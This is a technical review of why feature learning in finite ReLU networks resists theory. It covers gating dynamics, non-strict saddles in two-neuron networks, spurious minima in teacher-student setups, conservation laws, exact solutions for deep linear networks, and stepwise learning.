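# Why feature learning in finite ReLU networks resists theory: linearity, unstructured data, infinite width and a single hidden layer

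## What is feature learning, and what should a theory of it predict?

Feature learning is the process by which a neural network comes to compute useful properties of its inputs, called features, during training. To sort photos of cats from photos of dogs, a programmer could try to choose helpful measurements by hand, such as ear shape, and then combine them. A network trained on labelled photos learns its own measurements, and researchers widely credit this for the success of deep learning. They can inspect every weight and activation as the network trains, but they lack a general theory that predicts, from the data and the network's design, which features a network of ordinary size will learn and when each one will appear.

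### The network and its training

The simplest network in which the problem arises has one layer of neurons between input and output. For an input x, a list of d numbers, it computes

f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons. Neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and a single output weight vᵢ. It forms the weighted sum wᵢ·x, its preactivation, and then applies the function max(0, z), the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. (Practical networks often add a constant, the bias, to each preactivation. Theorists usually leave it out.) This is a one-hidden-layer network, though many papers count the two sets of weights and speak of a two-layer network.

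*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) writes a ReLU as the preactivation multiplied by a threshold, which is 1 when the preactivation is positive and 0 when it is negative. This threshold is neuron i's gate, gᵢ(x), and the gates of all the neurons for one input make up that input's activation pattern. Among inputs that share a pattern, the output is a linear function of x, so all the nonlinearity comes from changes in the pattern between inputs.

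In a deeper network, the outputs of the first hidden layer are the inputs to a second, which has its own weights and gates, and so on up to a final weighted sum. Width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers.

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each an input x with a desired output y. The squared loss is half the average of (y − f(x))² over the examples. Gradient descent works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. If the steps become infinitely small, the result is gradient flow, and training turns into a differential equation. For the network above, with r(x) = y − f(x) for the remaining error, the equations are

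dvᵢ/dt = average of r(x) max(0, wᵢ·x),

dwᵢ/dt = average of r(x) vᵢ gᵢ(x) x.

The gate in the second line means that a neuron's input weights respond only to the examples for which that neuron is on. Those examples depend on wᵢ, so the gates can change during training. The error r(x) contains the output of every neuron, so no neuron moves independently of the rest. We can write these equations down, but they are very hard to solve. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the obstacle is this complexity, not opacity.

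### Fixed features and learned ones

A feature is a function of the input that a hidden neuron computes, such as max(0, wᵢ·x). The word can also mean a direction in a hidden layer, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) uses this second meaning. In this sense, a layer can have more features than neurons, because the directions don't have to be at right angles to one another.

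A network can be trained without learning any features. If we draw the input weights wᵢ at random, freeze them, and train only the output weights vᵢ, training becomes linear regression on a fixed set of random features, which has long been an easy problem. The question is what we lose by not learning features.

A small example is the exclusive-or task, XOR. The input is two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. No linear function can do this, even with a constant c added. Its values at any two opposite inputs, x and −x, sum to 2c, whereas XOR demands a sum of +2 for one opposite pair and −2 for the other. Four ReLU neurons are enough. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give the network

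f(x) = ½ [max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂)].

For the input (1, −1), the first neuron has preactivation 2 and the others contribute nothing, so the output is 1. For (1, 1), only the third neuron is active, and the output is −1. Each neuron is active for exactly one of the four inputs.

Four neurons with random input weights may not be enough. The four inputs form two opposite pairs, and each neuron is on for two inputs, one from each pair. If all four neurons happen to be on for the same two inputs, the network outputs zero for the other two, whatever the output weights. In two dimensions, a few dozen random neurons can almost certainly fit all four inputs.

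Learning becomes harder when the two relevant numbers are among many irrelevant ones. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) studies inputs of d coordinates, each a coin flip, of which only two determine the label. Glasgow proved that standard stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches), applied to both layers of a ReLU network, learns the task from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The neural tangent kernel, which describes networks whose weights hardly change during training, needs about d². With a thousand coordinates, that is roughly a thousand examples against a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The intuition is that features fixed at random are no more sensitive to the relevant pair of coordinates than to any other, and there are about d²/2 pairs to tell apart.

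Trained neurons can turn towards the right pair. In Glasgow's proof, this happens in two phases. At first the network's output is close to zero, so the neurons barely influence one another, and in many of them the component along x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂ grows exponentially. Later the two layers reinforce each other. A neuron with a strong useful component acquires a large output weight, which makes its input weights grow faster.

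Yehudai and Shamir proved a starker separation for a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. Approximating this neuron with random features to a squared error of 1/50 requires either the number of features or the size of the output weights to grow exponentially with the input dimension d. The neuron in their theorem has a very large weight vector, with norm d², so the result does not show that random features fail on every neuron. But gradient-based methods learn single neurons easily, and a theory restricted to random features cannot explain that.

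Training all the weights does not guarantee that the features change. In the lazy regime, the loss can fall while the weights barely move and the features stay as they were at initialisation. In the rich regime, also known as the feature-learning regime, the features change substantially. Simon and colleagues illustrate both regimes with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a network of three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 0.1, its neurons rotate to the three target directions, but when the multiplier is 30, they barely move.

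### What counts as feature learning

Feature learning, as a working definition, is change in the hidden-layer representation during training that depends on the data and the task. Researchers agree on little more than this. According to Simon and colleagues, everyone accepts that, at a minimum, the hidden activations for a given input must change from their values at initialisation. But Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, see "no consensus on the very definition", nor any agreed set of quantities to measure.

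Researchers disagree about whether the change has to be useful. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) separates a weaker definition, which requires the network's tangent kernel to change noticeably, from a stricter one, which also requires the kernel to become better aligned with the task. A network whose kernel changes in ways that don't help with the task meets only the weaker definition. Calling a network "rich" also doesn't specify which kinds of features it learns. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out that different architectures and training procedures favour different kinds, all of which can count as rich.

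Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, contrast two uses of the term. People who reverse-engineer trained networks use it for components that match a concept a human would recognise, generally without a precise mathematical definition. Theorists define feature learning through the tangent kernel, which is precise but reveals little about what the network has learned. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among the field's open problems. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) proposes, as a first attempt, a definition based on whether the learned features measurably reduce estimation error.

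The choice of definition matters. Corti and colleagues analysed one-hidden-layer networks, with smooth activations instead of ReLUs, whose width grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The hidden weights shift and become correlated in ways that depend on the data, and the distance between the internal representations of two classes changes with the labels. Yet the network's average prediction has the same form as it would with fixed features, up to a rescaling. These networks learn features by the minimum definition, but someone who looked only at their average predictions would miss it.

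### What a theory should predict

The earliest theoretical questions about learning machines concerned what they can represent. The formula above answers that question for XOR, but it doesn't tell us what training will do. Two neurons are enough if the network can add a constant to its output, because |x₁ − x₂| − 1 is correct on all four inputs and the absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports six qualitatively different solutions among 296 two-neuron ReLU networks that converged when trained on XOR with gradient descent. Each of the six can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so neither the existence of a solution nor the final loss determines the features.

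Training can also fail to find a good solution. LaBonte and Muthukumar added a shortcut to the d-dimensional XOR task, a third coordinate that agrees with the label on nearly all examples. The network could still represent XOR exactly, but it learned the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut then suppressed the XOR features. After as much training as XOR alone would have required, accuracy approached 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it disagrees. Their proof applies when the share of examples where it disagrees shrinks as d grows. When that share is fixed, their preliminary experiments suggest that the network eventually learns XOR too, but keeps the shortcut.

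So a theory of feature learning has to be about training. Four things are worth asking of it:

- the loss at each moment of training;
- the order in which the network learns the parts of a task, and when;
- the features it has at the end;
- the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy, which Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, call the sample complexity.

A theory can predict one of these items without predicting the others. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, replaced a one-hidden-layer network with a form of polynomial regression whose training reduces to a few equations. These equations roughly reproduce the loss curves of real networks on simple targets. They also predict that, other things being equal, the product of two coordinates takes √2 times as many steps to learn as the square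 of one, which matched experiments. But the substitute has no individual neurons, so it cannot describe how neurons specialise, and it predicts the loss less well on targets where specialisation matters. Kunin and colleagues' method does follow individual neurons. When a network starts from very small weights, its loss tends to alternate between plateaus and sudden drops, and the method predicts the order, timing and size of the drops by working out which neuron will become active next. It covers only one-hidden-layer networks, and there is not yet a general proof that it matches gradient flow.

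### Four simplifying assumptions

Exact answers exist mostly for models that are linear in some respect, either in the input or in the weights. Simon and colleagues count several solvable special cases that are nonlinear in both, but no unified framework. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, name four assumptions on which the theories that do give insight still rely:

1. The network computes a linear function of its input, which means removing the ReLUs so that each layer only multiplies by a matrix.
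2. The inputs are random and without structure, typically independent Gaussian numbers, unlike images or sentences.
3. The hidden layers are infinitely wide, so that one can follow the population of neurons as a whole and ignore individuals.
4. There is only one hidden layer, so the network never builds learned features out of other learned features.

A theory may need only some of these assumptions. Glasgow's theorem covers finite-width ReLU networks with both layers trained in the standard way, but only with one hidden layer and inputs made of independent random bits. A linear network can have any depth and a finite width and can learn from structured data, but it cannot solve XOR. Jarvis and colleagues tried to avoid all four assumptions by matching a ReLU network to a gated deep linear network, in which externally supplied gates turn linear modules on and off for each input. Whether this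 succeeds depends on which calculation each assumption made possible and which part of feature learning it removed.

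## Why is even a two-neuron ReLU network hard to analyse?

Training can go wrong even in a ReLU network with two neurons, one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and a linear target. It is hard to analyse because the gates affect how the weights change and also depend on those weights.

### How gates enter the gradient

Under gradient flow, a neuron's input weights respond only to the examples for which its gate is on, because the gate is the slope of the ReLU. For n training examples x₁, …, xₙ with errors r(xₖ), we can write the equation for neuron i as

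dwᵢ/dt = vᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(xₖ) r(xₖ) xₖ.

Boursier and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that, for given errors, Dᵢ depends on the neuron's own weights only through the set of examples that activate it.

Each example x defines a boundary, wᵢ·x = 0, in the space of weight vectors. These boundaries cut the space into cones, and within each cone the neuron is active on the same examples. In two dimensions, 100 examples generally make 200 cones, so two neurons have 40,000 possible combinations of cones.

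As long as no neuron crosses a boundary, the output on every training example is a polynomial in the weights, and training follows one smooth set of equations. A crossing adds an example to the sum in Dᵢ or removes one. Suppose a neuron starts at w = (1, 0), there are two examples, (1, 1) and (−1, 2), and, for simplicity, the output weight and both errors stay at 1. The neuron is on only for (1, 1), so w moves diagonally, at rate (½, ½). At time 2 it reaches (2, 1), where its preactivation for (−1, 2) is zero. The neuron then switches on for (−1, 2) too, and w starts to move straight up, at rate (0, 1½).

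In real training the errors change too, and this shifts the time of the switch. If we knew all the switching times in advance, we could treat each smooth stretch separately and join them up. But the times depend on the path of the weights, which depends on the errors, which depend on every neuron. A switch in one neuron can therefore bring forward or delay the switches in another. (In one infinite-width limit the share of gates that switch tends to zero, which removes the problem.)

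Unlimited data smooths out the jumps, but the dependence on the weights remains. For Gaussian inputs, two neurons are both active on a fraction (π − θ)/(2π) of inputs, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. Averaging over the inputs replaces the gates with functions of θ, and θ changes during training.

### Two neurons and a linear target

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, analysed a case that sounds trivial. The inputs consist of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is a·x for some fixed vector a. Ordinary linear regression recovers a exactly from d examples. A ReLU network can also represent this target, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every number z. Write the network as

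f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ ReLU(w₂·x), with v₁ and v₂ positive.

The network matches the target when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a. One neuron is then active when a·x is positive, and the other is active when a·x is negative.

With unlimited data, Tinaz and colleagues proved, the gradient also vanishes at infinitely many other points:

v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca, for any c above 0 or below −1.

When c = 1, both neurons point along a. If a·x is positive, both are on and the output is 2a·x − a·x = a·x, which is correct. If a·x is negative, both are off, the output is zero, and the error is a·x. So the error is nonzero only where both neurons are off, and the product of error and gate is zero for every input. Training stalls even though the network is wrong on half of all inputs. Small random batches don't help here, since no example moves the weights. When c is below −1, both neurons point along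 −a, and the network is wrong on the other half.

The loss is the same at all these points. When a has length 1, a network that outputs zero has a loss of 1/2, which is half the average of (a·x)². Getting half of the inputs right reduces the loss to 1/4.

These points are saddles, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum. At an ordinary saddle, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so small deviations grow exponentially. Standard proofs that gradient descent escapes saddles rely on this growth. These saddles are non-strict, meaning that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Tinaz and colleagues computed the 2d + 2 curvatures at each saddle and found that d + 2 are zero and the others are positive.

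The loss does fall along some of the flat directions, but very gradually. Suppose v₁w₁ − v₂w₂ stays equal to a while a small angle θ opens between the neurons. Expanding the paper's formula for the loss, again with a of length 1, gives

loss ≈ 1/4 − |v₁w₁| |v₂w₂| θ³ / 6π.

Near the saddle with c = 1, an angle of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, lowers the loss by only 0.0001. The force that separates the neurons is proportional to θ², so halving the angle reduces it to a quarter. One of the paper's demonstrations held the output weights at 1 and −1. Gradient descent reached the solution from a start near the origin, but it reached a saddle when both neurons started near 1.5a.

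### How training can avoid the saddles

Despite these difficulties, Tinaz and colleagues proved that gradient descent on both layers finds the solution from a small random start. The number of examples must be at least a constant times d, which is the best possible scaling, and the two output weights must start with opposite signs. The probability of failure then shrinks exponentially with d. Their proof divides training into three phases.

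1. **Alignment.** While the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the error is close to a·x. Whatever its direction, each neuron is on for half of the inputs, and the average of (a·x)x over any such half contributes a/2. So w₁ moves at a rate of about v₁a/2 and w₂ at about −v₂a/2. The opposite output signs pull the neurons apart, until w₁ is within nine degrees of a and w₂ within nine degrees of −a.
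2. **Growth.** The directions are now nearly right, but the weights are still tiny. Each layer's rate of growth is proportional to the size of the other, so both grow exponentially. The time this takes depends on the logarithm of the starting scale.
3. **Refinement.** The products v₁w₁ and v₂w₂ converge to a and −a, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

The last phase relies on the squared gradient being at least 0.05 times the loss times the smaller of v₁² and v₂², which holds as long as the angle between the neurons is more than 90 degrees. The gradient then cannot vanish before the loss does. The angle is zero at every saddle, so to rule out saddles the proof only has to show that the neurons separate early and stay apart. The proof also needs the growth phase, because the bound is weak when the output weights are small.

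The theorem applies to a finite dataset, on which gates do switch. The proof avoids tracking individual switches by showing that, with enough examples, sums over the examples that turn on both gates in a pair are close to their Gaussian averages. This holds for all pairs of weight directions at once, so it holds for whatever directions the weights take during training. This way of handling gate switching relies on the assumption that the inputs have no structure.

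Earlier work by Boursier and Flammarion dealt with the switches differently, by placing conditions on the data that keep the neurons within a single cone after an early alignment phase. They also studied a linear target, but with networks of any width. They proved that when the number of examples is at least of order d³ log d, a network trained from small initial weights ends up close to the linear regression solution. It then doesn't fit noise in the labels, even if it is wide enough to do so, and predicts better on new data as a result. Tinaz and colleagues need fewer examples and don't need the conditions on the data, but their theorem covers only two neurons.

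The difficulty depends on the target as much as on the network. Luo, Wu and Lee (2018), in *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network*, proved that every local minimum is global in their two-neuron setting. According to Tinaz and colleagues, the target in that setting is a sum of two perpendicular ReLU neurons, all output weights are 1, and every saddle is strict. A linear target, though it looks simpler, requires two neurons with opposite directions and opposite output signs, and this requirement creates the flat saddles.

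### When both output weights have the same sign

If both output weights are positive, the network cannot output a negative number. Its best output is ReLU(a·x), which again has a loss of 1/4, and both neurons are off wherever the error is nonzero.

An output weight could change sign during training. Under gradient flow, it keeps its sign if its initial absolute value is at least the length of the neuron's initial input weight vector. Boursier and Flammarion adopt this condition for that reason. When Tinaz and colleagues drew the signs at random in their experiments, two-neuron networks got stuck only if both output weights started with the same sign. The signs match with probability 1/2, so their theorem sets them in advance.

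With k neurons, the chance that all signs agree is 2^(1−k), which is 1/8 for four neurons and 1/512 for ten. Wider networks in the experiments typically reached the global minimum, but they can represent the target in many ways. In a run with four neurons, none of them lined up with a or −a. Instead, the neurons with positive output weights added up to a, and those with negative output weights added up to −a.

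If a = p + q, then a·x = p·x + q·x, and one pair of neurons can represent p·x while another represents q·x. There are infinitely many ways to split a, so, as with XOR, zero loss does not determine the features. The features the network learns depend on its initial weights. Extra neurons make it harder to predict these individual features, although they make the loss easier to predict.

### Local minima in larger networks

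Larger networks can also have spurious local minima, where the loss is above its lowest possible value but no small change in the weights reduces it. Safran and Shamir (2017) note in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that even a single neuron can have many of these minima on a suitably chosen dataset. Some theorists had hoped the minima would disappear under more favourable conditions.

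Safran and Shamir tested this hope in a teacher-student setting, in which a fixed "teacher" network produces the labels and a "student" network learns to match it. Their teacher had k perpendicular neurons of equal length, the inputs were Gaussian, and all output weights were 1. They ran gradient descent until it almost stopped at a loss well above zero, then used exact computer arithmetic to prove that there was a true local minimum nearby. This proved that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. For k below 6, gradient descent always seemed to find the global minimum. Spurious minima were much rarer when the student had one more neuron than the teacher, and Safran and Shamir found none when it had two or more extra.

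Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) described these minima in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Because the inputs are Gaussian, they could replace the weights exactly with order parameters, which are the overlaps between weight vectors. The minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point against the teacher's. Such a neuron causes a large error, and the correctly aligned neurons adjust to offset it. The gradient is then zero, so gradient descent can't turn the misaligned neuron round.

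For a teacher with 17 neurons, the paper reports where 10,000 random starts ended:

| Student neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

A student of exactly the right size therefore learns all 17 features in only about one run in eight. Adding one neuron eliminates the family of minima with a single misaligned neuron, but families with two or more remain. These minima are new configurations that exist only in the wider network, rather than the old minima with an idle neuron added, so an analysis of the smaller network would miss them.

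Training the output weights as well made little difference. The share of runs that reached the global minimum was 13.24%, 67.91% and 99.48% for the three sizes. The figure for 19 neurons may be less reliable than the others, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives 77.50% when only the hidden layer is trained.

Training can get stuck even if the student starts with all but one of the teacher's features. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) placed m student neurons exactly on m of the teacher's m + 1 features and gave the last neuron a random direction. They let the output weights adapt infinitely faster than the hidden ones, which in the limit they studied leaves only the last neuron's direction to learn. Spurious minima still exist, but the neuron finds the missing feature with high probability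 if m is large enough and the input dimension is at least a constant times m², because a random start then very likely lies outside the region where training leads to one. They write that learning several neurons at once "remains largely unsolved in fully general settings".

### Describing training with fewer variables

If the full training equations are too hard to solve, equations with fewer variables might be easier. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves its output unchanged. So, while the gates are constant, the loss depends on each neuron only through the product uᵢ = vᵢwᵢ. In *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) asked when such products follow an equation that doesn't contain the separate weights.

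For a single neuron, the product rule gives

du/dt = v²D + (w·D)w,

which still contains v and w. But gradient flow keeps λ = v² − |w|² constant, and combining this with |u|² = v²|w|² gives

v² = ½ (λ + √(λ² + 4|u|²)).

Since w = u/v, the right-hand side of the equation for u now needs only u, the starting value λ and the vector D.

Marcotte and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of any depth have a similar reduction, with products of weights along paths through the network replacing u. It works whenever all the weights start nonzero, as they almost surely do under random initialisation.

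However, the shorter description saves only one variable per hidden neuron. A network with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 100,100 weights, and the shorter description still needs 100,000 variables. The result also holds only near a given setting of the weights. The reduction removes a redundancy in the weights but doesn't solve the switching problem, because the vector D still changes whenever a gate switches.

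Without the ReLUs, the same network would compute a linear function, which 1,000 numbers describe completely. Marcotte and colleagues showed that even the changes in these numbers during training generally cannot be described by an equation in those numbers alone, unless the two layers start in a particular balance.

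## What does removing the nonlinearity make solvable, and what does it hide?

Without its ReLUs, a network with one hidden layer is the simplest deep linear network and computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. Row i of W₁ holds the input weights wᵢ of hidden neuron i, and column i of W₂ holds its output weights vᵢ, one for each output. The network is linear in its input but not in its weights, because it multiplies W₂ by W₁, so training it is still a nonlinear problem. But the problem has an exact solution for certain initial weights.

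### Solving the network one mode at a time

Training depends on the data only through two averages. K, the average of xxᵀ, records how the inputs correlate with one another, and C, the average of yxᵀ, records how they correlate with the desired outputs. Gradient flow on the squared loss gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁K),

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁K)W₁ᵀ,

where τ sets the unit of time. The gates have gone, but the equations still contain products of three weight matrices.

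Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found a case in which these equations separate into independent equations, each for a single number. The first assumption is that the inputs are whitened, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. K is then the identity matrix and drops out of the equations. The remaining matrix, C, is a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength s (its singular value). The input directions of different modes are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions.

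A simple example has two inputs and two outputs, with y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. The stronger mode, with s = 3, carries x₁ + x₂ to both outputs equally. The weaker mode, with s = 1, carries x₁ − x₂ to the first output with a plus sign and to the second with a minus sign.

Now suppose that the initial weights line up with these modes. The first layer multiplies each input direction by a number p and sends it to a hidden direction of its own. The second layer multiplies that by q and sends it to the matching output direction. The modes then don't interact, and each one follows

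τ dp/dt = q(s − pq),

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

Multiplying the first equation by p and the second by q makes the right-hand sides equal, so p² − q² never changes. If the two layers start balanced, with p = q, they stay balanced. The mode's strength in the network as a whole, a = pq, then obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Simon and colleagues class this as a Bernoulli equation, a type that becomes linear after a change of variable (here, to 1/a). Its solution is an S-shaped curve:

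a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)], where a₀ is the starting value.

At first a grows exponentially at rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s. It reaches half of its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). From a₀ = 0.001, the mode with s = 3 reaches that point at about 1.33τ and the mode with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its final strength. The loss therefore falls in two stages, from 5 to a plateau near 0.5 and later to zero. On the plateau, the network outputs roughly 1.5(x₁ + x₂) for both y₁ and y₂. Making a₀ ten times smaller delays the strong mode by 0.38τ and the weak one by 1.15τ, which lengthens the plateau.

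The solution rests on these assumptions:

- The network has no activation functions or biases, and at least as many hidden neurons as there are modes.
- The loss is the squared error, and training is gradient flow with the same learning rate in both layers.
- The inputs are whitened.
- The initial weights are aligned with the modes of C, and different modes use perpendicular hidden directions.
- The two layers start balanced, with a small but nonzero positive a₀ in every mode.

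Random weights satisfy neither of the last two conditions, but small random weights come close to both as they grow. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) proves a version of this for alignment. While the weights are small, their component along a mode of strength s grows like e^(st), in units where τ = 1. If all components start near 0.001, then by the time the component with s = 3 reaches 1, the component with s = 1 has reached only 0.01, so nearly all the weight lies along the strongest mode. The weights also become nearly balanced because p² − q² is conserved, so a difference of about 0.000001 stays that small while p and q grow to order 1.

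For a deeper network with m weight matrices, all aligned and balanced, the same steps give τ da/dt = m a^(2−2/m) (s − a).

### Why conserved quantities help

The constant p² − q² is one piece of a larger conservation law. The training equations for W₁ and W₂ imply that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ always change at the same rate, so the whole matrix

W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂

stays constant, with any data and from any starting weights. Its entry for neurons i and j is wᵢ·wⱼ − vᵢ·vⱼ. A ReLU network keeps only the diagonal entries, |wᵢ|² − |vᵢ|², one for each hidden neuron.

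The gates explain the difference. In a ReLU network with one output, neuron i moves at rate vᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ sums the errors over the examples that switch it on. Substituting this into the entry for neurons i and j gives

d/dt (wᵢ·wⱼ − vᵢvⱼ) = (Dᵢ − Dⱼ)·(vᵢwⱼ − vⱼwᵢ).

In a linear network every neuron responds to every example, so Dᵢ = Dⱼ and the right-hand side is zero. In a ReLU network this is guaranteed only while the two neurons have the same gates on all examples.

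Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) asked in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* whether these lists of conserved quantities are complete. A quantity that every dataset conserves must stay constant along every direction in which some dataset can move the weights, and along any new direction reached by alternating between datasets. They subtracted the number of independent directions from the number of weights to get the number of independent conservation laws. For one hidden layer without biases, they proved that neither kind of network has any further independent laws. Their numerical checks found none for deeper networks either, but this has not been proved. These results hold exactly only for gradient flow, and approximately for training in finite steps or random batches.

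The earlier network with 1,000 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 100,100 weights. Its linear version generally has 5,050 independent conserved quantities, by the formula of Marcotte and colleagues, while its ReLU version has 100.

With enough conserved quantities, one can solve the problem from any starting point. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, did this for a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, when all the inputs lie on a single line. Each neuron then has two weights that matter, its output weight v and the component w of its input weights along the line. With suitable units, both change in proportion to the same error r:

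dv/dt = rw and dw/dt = rv.

So w + v grows at rate r and w − v shrinks at rate r. At any moment, all the sums in the network have grown by the same factor and all the differences have shrunk by that factor, so one function of time describes every neuron. This fits the count of conserved quantities, since 100 such neurons have 200 relevant weights and 199 conserved quantities, which leaves one unknown.

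This solution holds for any initial weights, so it includes both lazy and rich training. The square of the learning speed is the sum of two terms, one depending on the correlation between input and output and the other on the initial weights. Training is lazy when the initial-weight term dominates and the layers start unaligned. Otherwise the network learns features by changing the sizes of the two layers' weights and how well the layers align. The layers usually align if the initial output is too small and can become less aligned if it is too large. Xu and Ziyin saw similar alignment in a four-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits.

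Xu and Ziyin warn that in more general cases there can be far fewer conserved quantities than weights, which "potentially implies the impossibility of solving a more general model than ours". For the linear network with 1,000 inputs, the conservation laws would leave 95,050 variables undetermined. But the count includes only quantities conserved for every dataset, so it doesn't prove that a model is unsolvable. Special data or a special start can still make the problem solvable. If the two-input, two-output example has 100 hidden neurons, the conservation laws leave six variables undetermined, and the aligned, balanced start used by Saxe and colleagues reduces these to two.

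*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) identifies the lack of universal invariants as the key obstacle to describing the features that ReLU networks learn. According to the paper, most work on the question compensates with assumptions about the data, such as that a linear function can separate the classes or that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another.

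### What disappears with the ReLU

A linear network learns nothing from XOR. The average of yx over the four inputs is zero, so C is zero and no mode has any strength. The best the network can do is output zero everywhere, with a loss of ½.

Labels chosen by coin flips also give C = 0 when there is plenty of data. A linear network therefore trains the same way on XOR, whose labels follow an exact rule, as it does on random labels. More generally, its training depends on the data only through K and C, which are second-order statistics, meaning averages of products of two numbers.

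Adding layers changes the course of training but doesn't let the network compute any new functions, because the product W₃W₂W₁ is still a single matrix. A narrow layer can rule some functions out, since it limits the rank of the product, which is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

Without gates, the individual neurons also lose their meaning. If we rotate the hidden layer, replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ for a rotation R, the network computes the same function and its output follows the same course through training. The data can determine which input directions the hidden layer represents, but not which neuron represents which direction. A linear network therefore can't show how neurons specialise, which is much of what one would want to know about a ReLU network. (Gated deep linear networks bring gates back by supplying them from outside.)

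Linear and ReLU networks also get stuck differently. A linear network can linger at a solution whose rank is too low, but Zhang and colleagues note that this point is always a saddle. The network can't get trapped the way a ReLU student does when one of its neurons points against the teacher's.

### Stepwise learning

The alternation of plateaus and drops also occurs in many nonlinear networks. In the two-mode example, the network's rank rises from 0 to 1 to 2. For ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar rise in the number of kinks, which are places where the slope of the output changes because a gate switches.

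Their explanation begins with a network that is too narrow to fit the data. Suppose it has one ReLU neuron and has reached its best solution, so its gradient is zero. A wider network can compute the same function by splitting this neuron into several whose input weights point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues proved that the wider network's gradient is then also zero. Under mild conditions the point is a saddle, since the extra neurons could reduce the loss if their weights pointed in different directions.

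They also proved that neurons with proportional weights stay proportional during training. If one neuron has weights (w, v) and another has (2w, 2v), both have the same gates on every example and therefore the same D, so the second moves twice as fast as the first. A group of such neurons acts as one neuron for the rest of training. In a linear network, the same holds for any set of neurons whose weights are linear combinations of one another. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one along certain paths through weight space, and these paths connect saddles. Stepwise learning happens when training stays close to these paths.

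Whether training does stay close depends on the network. In a linear network, it stays close because strong modes grow faster than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues found a different reason in networks whose hidden units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified version of the attention layers in language models. In these networks, a unit that starts slightly ahead pulls away from the others. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v². If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1. Under dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9 by the time the first reached 1.

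Adding neurons to a linear network should therefore barely affect its plateaus if it already has enough neurons. Adding neurons to a quadratic network should shorten its plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. If all modes of the data have equal strength, the intermediate plateaus should vanish in a linear network but not in a quadratic one. Simulations confirmed these predictions.

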